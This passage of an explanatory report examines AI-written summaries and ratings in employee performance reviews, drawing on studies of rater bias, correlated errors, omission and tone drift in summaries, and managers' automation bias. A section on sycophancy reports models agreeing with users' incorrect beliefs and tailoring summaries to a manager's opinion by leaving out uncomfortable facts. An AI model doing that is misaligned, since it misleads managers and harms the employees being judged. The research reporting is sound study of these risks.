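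GPT-5-mini received the same information and made this adjustment almost perfectly. For a page with 80% correct, its typical rating was about 62, close to the statistically best estimate. Human raters made a similar one on average, but they disagreed widely about workers with the same result. What the rater had seen and whether a bonus was at stake together explained 27% of the variance in human ratings and 99% in the model's.

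Kusterer and Sliwka had also told some randomly chosen raters that the worker's bonus would depend on the rating. These raters gave about 10 points more for the same page, an increase worth about 20 cents to the worker. The bonus gave them no reason to think the work was better, so the extra points look like generosity. The model's ratings did not change when its prompt mentioned the bonus. On average, its ratings were about 9 points closer to the truth than the human ratings when no bonus depended on them, and about 13 points closer when one did.

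So leniency and central tendency returned where the standard was vague, and mostly disappeared where the model had a result to rate and other people's results to compare it with. The wording of the scale still mattered. With the kind of labels most companies use, the model gave 56.5% of the online workers a 3, apparently because it had no guidance on how good a result must be to exceed expectations.

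The experiments support the claim that an AI rater is consistent, but they did not test whether it makes good use of a whole year's evidence. The model never had to find one difficult fault among hundreds of tickets or weigh work from March against work from December, so recency bias was not tested. Halo effects were not tested either, because the model gave each person only one overall score. Rilke and Sliwka also did not ask it to write a summary, where changes in wording and emphasis could mislead a manager even if the implied score was right. The support engineer's job is also much more like running a company than typing out images, in that there is no agreed measure of how well he did it.

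### When five opinions are worth little more than one

In the last of these experiments, the human raters were sensible on average but individually erratic, which is when averaging helps. If five people rate the engineer and their errors are unrelated, some will rate him too high and others too low, so much of the error will cancel.

How much cancels depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that n raters each have an error with variance s², and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error contains n terms for the raters' own variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of different raters, each equal to rs². Dividing the total by n² gives:

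variance of the average error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With five raters and s² = 1, independent errors give a variance of 0.2. Now suppose that all five use the same AI to read the record and draft their comments, and that their errors therefore correlate at 0.8. The variance is 0.8 + 0.2/5, or 0.84, so the five opinions are worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. More raters would hardly help:

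| Correlation between raters' errors | 1 rater | 5 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The 0.8 is an assumption, because Rilke and Sliwka did not measure how strongly errors correlate between different AI models, or between people who use the same one. But their model gave nearly identical ratings to workers with identical results, so asking it five times about the same evidence would have added almost nothing. Human errors are also correlated, because colleagues talk to each other and all hear about an employee's reputation. The realistic comparison is therefore between moderately correlated human errors and highly correlated AI errors.

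In the first group of managers that Scullen and colleagues studied, performance accounted for 21 points of the variance in ratings, and rater effects and random error together for 73. If we ignore the rater's position and treat the 73 points as error, performance makes up 22% of the variance in one person's rating. Averaging five independent ratings reduces the error to 14.6 points and raises performance's share to 59%. If the errors correlate at 0.8, that share rises only to 26%. A company that gives every reviewer the same AI draft could lose most of the benefit of asking five people, even if each comment became slightly more accurate.

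An AI is more likely to improve on human ratings when only the direct manager would otherwise have rated the employee. It then only has to make smaller errors than one busy human, whose own habits may affect the score more than the employee's work does. To beat the average of five independent raters, the AI would need an error variance below a fifth of one human's. It could achieve that on a task like the online typing test, but there is no good evidence that it could when rating a support engineer.

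The kind of error matters as well as its size. If an AI gives everyone half a point too much, the ranking stays intact and the company can correct the scores by subtracting half a point. Twelve managers who differ in generosity are harder to correct for, and an employee's score depends on whose team she is in. Because an AI's errors repeat, the company can also look for them by testing it on employees whose work experts have examined closely. The same test is less useful for hundreds of managers, because their habits may change.

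Repeating the same judgment does harm when the AI undervalues a particular kind of work. If it gives too little credit for fixing difficult faults, which leaves few closed tickets, it will underrate the support engineer year after year, even under a new manager, along with everyone else who does similar work. A human manager might make the same mistake, but the engineer's next manager might not. If the engineer appeals and the second reviewer uses the same AI on the same tickets, the second review will probably repeat the error.

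One consistent rater is therefore better when the company has a clear standard, the record contains the evidence, and the alternative is a single manager with her own habits or motives. Several inconsistent people are better when each has seen something different, as long as they write down their judgments before reading the AI's. The colleague who heard the engineer calm the customer can add a fact missing from the tickets, but she may not think to mention it if she starts from a draft based on them.

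## What an AI summary keeps, drops and rewords

People who pass on a conclusion usually leave out the doubts they had while reaching it. James March and Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, named this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). It happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on only the inference. The recipient can do little to check the inference, so she has to rely on her confidence in the sender. March and Simon concluded that people who absorb uncertainty gain influence over decisions. They were writing about human staff, and they did not treat the practice as misconduct, since no large organisation could work if everybody forwarded all the evidence.

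Suppose a colleague of the support engineer writes in the team chat, "I think he may have missed the first alert on Tuesday, but I was out that morning." An intermediary who reported that he missed the alert, knowing he had answered it, would be lying. One who confused him with another engineer would be making an error. Reporting "May have missed an alert on Tuesday, says a colleague who was out" is ordinary compression, because it is shorter but still shows the manager how weak the evidence is. Reporting "Missed an alert on Tuesday" is uncertainty absorption. It may well be true, but the manager can no longer tell that it rests on a guess by somebody who wasn't there.

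### Three true summaries of one month

Suppose that the record of the engineer's March is complete, and even includes a message in which the customer said it was thinking of leaving. A language model could still turn that record into any of these summaries:

| Summary of March | Rating a manager might give |
|---|---|
| "Closed 31 tickets against a team average of 58. Replied slowly on two urgent cases. Colleagues find him helpful." | 2 |
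| "Found the cause of a recurring fault at a large customer that had considered leaving. The customer stayed. Colleagues find him helpful." | 5 |
| "Handled routine tickets and one longer investigation. Reply times varied. Colleagues find him helpful." | 3 |

The ratings are guesses, but few managers would give all three the same score. The first summary leaves out the fault, and the second leaves out the ticket count and the slow replies. The third covers everything and sounds the most balanced, but it is so general that the manager can't tell whether the employee had a good month. The order of the facts also matters. "He found the cause of the fault but closed only 31 tickets" sounds like a criticism, but swapping the two facts makes it sound like praise.

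Human summaries also select and reword, so the changes an AI summary makes matter only if they are large enough to affect a rating. They matter more if they tend to go in the same direction, because then they won't cancel out over twelve employees or twelve months.

### Which facts survive

No published study appears to compare AI summaries of employees' work with the underlying records, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of text. The closest are social care notes, which professionals write about a person and others use to decide what help that person gets. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used notes on 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four models summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the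 models.

Gemma, a Google model from 2024, used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. It used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often about a medical history. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Llama 3, a Meta model from the same year, showed no significant differences between men and women on any of Rickman's measures.

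Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses. Across about 1.6 million opportunities to do so, they produced 18 medical terms that were not in the notes, so the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries. A care manager reading one of those summaries would probably find nothing false in it.

The study did not test whether care managers would have given the women less help, and a 5% gap in word counts may not change many decisions. Both models were small, and no note was longer than 500 words. For an employer, the difference between the models is more informative than the size of the gap. Two tools of the same generation treated the same notes differently, which nobody could have discovered by reading one person's summary.

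*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omission is hard to find because it leaves nothing in the summary to check. The paper proposes a method that tests whether a model's support for a summary depends on a particular fact being in the source. On 80 matched pairs of covered and omitted facts, the method told the two apart with 76% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but it did much worse when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. Somebody also has to name the fact first, which the support engineer's manager couldn't do because she doesn't know about the fault.

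Repetition may also affect what a summary keeps. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of consumer reviews favour themes that many reviews share, and so give too much weight to fake reviews, which resemble each other more than genuine ones do. If AI summaries of work behave similarly, they could drop a fault that happened once and keep a pattern that runs through 31 tickets. Several near-identical peer comments, each drafted by an AI after a colleague clicked "great work", could also outweigh one specific observation.

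Position in the source has a smaller effect, at least in recent models. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarising 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. It split each source into thirds and counted how often the summary was clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle. This happened in 4.0% to 7.6% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of text. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), covers more models and gives an average of 10.12%. Favouring the opening may have been right in some of these cases, since writers often put the most important point first.

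*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than that study did, by hiding the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moving that document around. In English, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 varied by only 2.1 percentage points with the document's position, compared with 6.8 points for the smallest model tested. This is reassuring for a manager who asks a specific question about March, but less so for one who reads a summary of the month, because a model writing a summary has no question to guide it and must also decide what to mention. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first. A summary of tickets in date order could similarly favour the tickets that come first, though nobody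 seems to have tested this with current models.

### How the facts sound

Alessa and colleagues also measured framing, defined as whether a text was positive, neutral or negative overall. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and summary. For the product reviews, three of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16.0% of their summaries, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, changed it in 34.5%. For the news interviews, the range was 21.9% to 26.2%.

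The summaries rarely changed positive sentiment to negative or negative to positive. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the changes in the product reviews, and a little over half of those in the interviews, were from positive or negative to neutral, and the most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral. If peer feedback behaved the same way, an excellent employee's summary would contain less praise and a weak employee's would contain less criticism. Managers who already give most people a 3 would then have even less reason to give a different rating.

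But a change in framing is not always a mistake. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's price, apps and speed, complained about its storage and battery, and finally said they were returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative, so the summary counted as changing the framing. But it included the decision to return the tablet and most of the reasons, and a shopper could reasonably prefer the summary to the original review. The percentages measure how often the framing changed, so they are an upper limit on how often the change misled anyone.

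To test whether framing affects decisions, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. Because the researchers chose extreme cases, the result shows that reframing can change a decision, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

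More recently, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, often because of loose wording or added background. At those rates, a digest with ten sentences on each of twelve employees would include about three sentences that contradict the record and 18 that go beyond it.

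The browsers also toned articles down. About 35% of negative articles received a more neutral summary, while 9% of neutral articles received a more negative one. Summaries of articles that expressed anger were less angry in 56% of cases, ranging from 42% in Comet to 73% in Edge. Xia and colleagues regard this mostly as an improvement, which is fair for news. In a support engineer's record, however, a customer's anger is evidence of how serious the fault was, and the repair looks routine if a summary turns three furious messages into "the customer raised concerns".

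*Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization* (2026) calls this shift towards a neutral tone "sentiment drift". It attributes the drift to the training stage that fits models to human preferences, especially to a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If that is right, a more capable model won't necessarily drift less.

AI summaries can make the tone of their sources more positive as well as more neutral. According to *Soft Deception by Design*, a researcher's slides on the website of the US Federal Trade Commission, AI summaries of hotel reviews sound more positive than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. The equivalent at work would be a struggling new hire with little work on record, whose manager most needs an accurate account.

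### How doubt disappears

Two studies come close to measuring uncertainty absorption, which is harder to measure than tone. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), checked whether conclusions applied only to the people or circumstances studied, or made a general claim. The odds of a general claim were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the original texts. In a digest, the same change would turn "replied slowly on two urgent cases in March" into "replies slowly on urgent cases". The new wording presents slow replies in one month, which the fault might explain, as a general trait of the employee.

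The other study, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), reports that summarising transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges, though this varied with the summaries' design. Formal expressions of uncertainty increased, but by less than the conversational ones fell. Colleagues who comment on each other in a chat mostly use conversational hedges, such as "I think" and "not sure, but".

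AI models can also change the meaning of a text they are asked only to edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with an expert's feedback on each. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning more than the students did when they revised their own essays. This matters for companies like JPMorgan, whose rules let a chatbot help write a review as long as the manager makes the judgments.

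In one essay, the student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps", so that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A manager who asks for a grammar check on "perhaps he is not ready for promotion" should therefore read the result as carefully as a new draft.

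Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use a language model. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. The model may not explain all of this difference, because participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Unlike the news summaries, the edits added both positive and negative words, so an AI that makes a complaint milder when it summarises may make the same complaint stronger when it edits.

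The closest parallel to a performance review in this research is academic peer review, where one expert judges another's work in writing. One study compared pairs of reviews for about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. In each pair, detection software had classed one review as human and the other as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average. They also put less weight on how clear and significant the research was, and more on whether others could reproduce it. Both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, so the quality of the papers can't explain the difference. Differences between the reviewers might explain it, since people who let an AI write a review, against the conference's rules, may have read the paper less carefully or cared less about the score.

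### When the manager has already given her opinion

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Researchers have mostly studied it in answers to questions. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% depending on the model. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT even adjusted its reasoning and vocabulary to political views it could only infer from what users had written earlier.

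Such agreement is at least visible when a question has a right answer. Two of the forms of sycophancy described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) would be much harder to see in a summary: leaving out a relevant concern because it would be uncomfortable to raise, and matching the user's certainty when the evidence doesn't justify it. For example, the engineer's manager might get a summary that contains only true sentences but lists the slow replies and leaves out the fault.

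The closest test on summaries varied the reader's stated role rather than their opinion. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025), OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised 200 Swiss court decisions for different readers, including prosecutors and defence lawyers. Two other models then checked which facts each summary included. In the criminal cases, summaries for defence lawyers included facts that helped the defendant at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than facts that hurt him. Summaries for no particular reader had a gap of almost 5 points in the same direction, so by this measure the role hardly mattered.

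Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference in a sample of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Counting facts probably misses emphasis and argument, which people notice. Part of the gap also comes from the prompts, which the models largely followed. The defence prompt asked for arguments that supported the client and for rebuttals of the other side, while the prosecutor prompt asked for both incriminating and exculpatory facts.

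A manager's opinion probably affects the summary she gets, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. A company could easily do so by giving a model the same month of records with three different prompts: one that calls the employee slow, one that calls him excellent and one that gives no opinion. It could then compare which facts appear in each summary.

### Dellarocas's warning and his alternative

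Dellarocas warns that AI drafting makes reviews sound alike and equally convincing. He offers no data, but both parts of the warning have some support. The essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied did become more alike, and edits by three companies' models moved them in the same direction. The evidence on whether polish makes readers more trusting is mixed. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed research abstracts to 69 people, most of whom had or were studying for a doctorate. The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts involved AI. They rated human abstracts that an AI had edited as the clearest and most trustworthy, and those that an AI had written from scratch as the worst. The model was a small one from 2024, so the low ratings for its own abstracts may not apply to current systems. The result for edited abstracts fits Dellarocas's warning, because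 a manager who drafts a review and has a chatbot polish it is doing much the same thing.

Dellarocas argues that companies are using AI for the wrong task in reviews, not that they should stop using it there. Reviews have long missed contributions that no metric covers, such as helping a colleague or saving a failing project, because finding the evidence took too long. AI makes that search quick. He suggests that managers ask AI for examples of times when the employee changed a project's direction or helped somebody solve a technical problem, instead of asking it for a draft. Each example would link to the original document, and the AI would give no ratings, so the manager would interpret the evidence herself.

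This would help the support engineer, because a search for problems he solved would probably find the fault that a summary organised around ticket counts leaves out. It would also limit uncertainty absorption if the manager opens the links, since she would then see the evidence along with the claim.

The proposal has drawbacks that Dellarocas doesn't fully address. A search for good examples can make almost any employee look impressive, and it doesn't show the manager how typical those examples are. To protect employees from surveillance, he would let them see the examples first and choose which ones go into the review, but this turns the evidence into a kind of self-report. He would also exclude private messages and casual conversations, where much of the help between colleagues takes place, so an engineer who talks a new hire through a problem in a direct message would get no more credit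 than under the old system.

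## When managers trust the summary and when they check

Dellarocas's links to original documents would help the support engineer only if his manager opened them, and the third premise is that managers seldom do. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often managers open the record behind an AI summary. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Several concern hiring, and most gave people a score or a recommendation instead of a summary.

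### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Trust is what a person believes about a system, and reliance is what she does with its output. A manager can distrust her digest and still copy from it because she has nothing else. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts what is right and rejects what is wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, use the terms misuse and disuse for the two ways of failing at this:

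| | The summary is right | The summary is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The manager accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Misuse |
| The manager rejects it | Disuse | Appropriate reliance |

A company can easily log how often managers accept AI summaries, but that figure counts correct and mistaken acceptances together. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are right. One manager accepts those 90 and rejects the other ten. Another accepts 80 of the right ones and all ten wrong ones. Both accept 90% of the summaries, but only the first catches any errors. Frequent rejection isn't evidence of careful checking either, since a manager who rejected half the summaries at random would catch about five of the ten errors and throw out about 45 good summaries. The same problem arises for anyone who supervises AI agents by reading their reports.

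Irons and colleagues ran an experiment that allows both kinds of mistake to be estimated. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had planted errors. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the last group saw another AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the overall acceptance and accuracy that the researchers report:

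| What people could check against | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

The AI explanations saved time, but people who read them let through more than twice as many errors as people who had the article. The overall figures did not reveal this, because the groups were equally confident and did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 86%.

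The explanations were a hard test because the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An AI told to look for mistakes might have done better. But people with the full article also accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though their whole task was to check the answers and Irons and colleagues had excluded anyone who repeatedly failed to open the article. Opening the record therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error.

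### People who follow wrong advice

Automation bias means following a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, quotes a definition that distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the support engineer's manager marked him down for a slow reply that never happened, that would be an error of commission. Her not knowing about the customer's fault is closer to an error of omission. Researchers mostly test for errors of commission, because it is easy to plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it.

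Experts make such errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a large language model similarly misled physicians.

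In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants recruited online in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control which group it favoured and by how much.

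Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI had a moderate bias, modelled on tests of real systems, their choices followed its recommendations almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. When the AI recommended only white candidates for those jobs, participants favoured them about 90% of the time. Distrust gave limited protection, since even people who called the recommendations poor were much less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

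However, following the AI did not make these participants' choices worse. They had four equally good candidates for three places, so they needed some way to break the tie, and the recommendation was as good as any. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would follow an AI that recommended a clearly worse candidate. They also dropped 345 of 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unsuitable person, whom the AI never recommended, so some people were hardly reading the résumés.

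The study is more relevant to a manager because the candidates were equal, so each choice was defensible and the bias appeared only across many choices. The support engineer's manager could find every page of her digest reasonable and never notice that it undervalues everyone who takes on difficult faults.

### People who ignore good advice

Other researchers find the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people saw an algorithm make a mistake. They then lost confidence in it and became less willing to use its predictions, although it was still more accurate than the human forecasts.

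The largest experiment on personnel decisions, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), found little reliance on AI. The researchers, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and showed each of them 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

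The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One decided without AI, one saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two AI groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally often, so the warning did not make them more careful with the discriminatory one. But they did not follow either AI very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

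Even this weak reliance changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. A small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can change the overall result even if most people believe they are deciding for themselves.

Before seeing any applicants, the professionals had stated which types of people they favoured, and these preferences predicted their choices about as strongly with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to favour candidates they preferred, so a human check can add one bias while failing to remove another. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's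 news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people followed both AIs equally but leaves out how rarely they followed either, so a reader could easily think the professionals had deferred to the AI.

Wilson's participants followed the AI closely, while these professionals hardly did. The two experiments differ in many ways, but much of the gap may come from how easily participants could form their own view. The professionals had just written down what they were looking for and saw only six short facts about each applicant, so they could form a view in seconds. Wilson's participants had to read five résumés in four minutes and had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. If this explanation is right, managers will rely on AI most when judging the employees they know least about.

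Managers may also reject an AI's judgement for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each evaluated a hypothetical employee and could choose whether to use an algorithm's rating. About 60% used the rating when it was high, and about 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

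Letting managers adjust the final score made no difference. When they could instead change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used the low rating, apparently because they felt they understood it. UNSW Business School presents this as a solution. It solves the problem of managers avoiding bad news, but using the rating more is an improvement only when the rating is right.

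This experiment also distinguishes rejecting an account from checking it. Suppose the support engineer's manager likes him, sees the 2.6, and gives him a 3 to avoid an awkward conversation. She hasn't opened a ticket and still doesn't know about the fault, but an auditor might count her override as evidence of independent judgement.

Concern for appearances may push people away from AI too. In the experiments in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI advice when an evaluator would see how much they had used it. Evaluators did give lower scores to people who had relied on it more. A manager whose own boss values independence might therefore change a draft just to show she had read it.

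### Warnings, responsibility and compressed data

Companies such as Citi tell managers that they remain responsible for the final review. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a reminder makes people check, and whether the amount of compression matters. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, acted as HR staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants.

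A dashboard opened on an overview of the AI's assessments, and participants could click through to each applicant's qualifications and then to a chatbot interview. The researchers planted three errors for each job, which participants could find only by leaving the overview. Two applicants scored well although they did not meet an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the system had not recognised the academic title "Magister".

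One group of participants received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should verify the assessments. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
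|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Only the warning significantly increased checking, and neither instruction significantly improved people's choices. The extra checking still made people more confident. Those who had read the warning rated their own decisions 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the group with basic instructions.

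The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Across all participants, those who opened more detail pages chose better, with correlations between .34 and .49. This is some evidence that checking helps, although conscientious people might both check more and choose better anyway.

Research on warnings in other settings is divided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a fictitious medical diagnosis and concludes that warnings reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning probably helps more when it tells people what kind of error to look for, but none of these experiments settles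 that.

Kupfer and colleagues also varied how compressed the overview was. Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The researchers expected the single percentage to discourage checking. Participants who saw it spent less time on the overview (106 seconds instead of 181 for the first job), but they explored the other pages just as much and chose just as well. *Check the box!* recommends less compressed data in its abstract to reduce automation bias, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

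The experiment had only 93 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. People may also look for more information when they see a bare percentage because it is so obviously incomplete. They might not do so after reading a fluent paragraph about the support engineer, because it already looks like an explanation. Nobody seems to have compared the two, so a written summary could have a worse effect on checking than a score.

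### Less time for each record

A manager with more direct reports has less time to check each account. According to Harter, 13% of US managers oversee at least 25 people. Splitting 96 hours a month among 25 people instead of twelve leaves less than four hours for each person instead of eight. Fortune (2026) argues that managers drop coaching and mentoring first when they have twelve people instead of six. Checking would have to fit into the same hours.

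Checking a digest could be quick or very slow, depending on how hard the evidence is to find. Ten sentences on each of twelve employees make 120 sentences. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article took 46 seconds, and at that rate per sentence a manager could check all 120 in about an hour and a half. But those people were searching one short article, while a manager has to search a month of tickets and messages. If each sentence took her five minutes, checking would take ten hours for twelve employees and almost 21 hours for 25. Few managers would spend a fifth of their managing time on that.

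Links to the evidence would make checking easier, but, as with Rippling's reports, only for what the system included. The search program in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had a similar limit, because it picked its three passages for their similarity to the AI's answer.

None of the personnel experiments varied how many people a participant had to judge, so the effect of a larger team on checking is an inference, though a reasonable one. Kupfer and colleagues note that automation bias often appears when people have several tasks and a heavy workload, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists time pressure among the reasons clinicians accept wrong suggestions. Wilson's four-minute limit may have had a similar effect, but the experiment can't show how much it mattered because every participant had the same limit.

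### From recommendations to summaries

The experiments by Wilson, by Gaudeul and by Lin and their colleagues all concern recommendations or scores. A manager can check a recommendation against what she already knows and reject it. A summary is harder to reject because it supplies part of what she knows. Algorithm aversion therefore protects her less, because if she distrusts the summary, she still has to open the tickets or rely on an older impression.

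Employees at a multinational financial services firm rate themselves each year, and their managers normally see these self-ratings before giving their own. In 2016 a software fault hid the self-ratings, and Harvard Kennedy School describes how Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025) studied the effect. Managers' ratings fell on average and matched the self-ratings less closely, so in other years managers had been giving the self-ratings some weight. Without them, managers appear to have relied on the previous year's ratings instead. The evidence is valuable because it comes from real appraisals, but it concerns human self-ratings, not AI text.

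In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested AI summaries directly. They asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first saw the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. The researchers took the summaries from Amazon and rewrote them into positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

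For someone with an average opinion beforehand, the summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 if it came after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, and when they conflicted with the summary, people moved more towards the reviews. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even in some cases where the summary had influenced them more.

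This is fairly good news for a manager who opens the record, since reading it can correct a first impression created by a summary. Reading some of the record first would be better still. But Wang and colleagues showed everyone the reviews, of which there were only four, so the experiment can't show how many people would have looked for them on their own. They cite earlier research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links.

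Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, possibly because the product descriptions had already given people favourable opinions that had little room to rise. Managers may react differently from shoppers to bad news, because they have to keep working with the employee it concerns.

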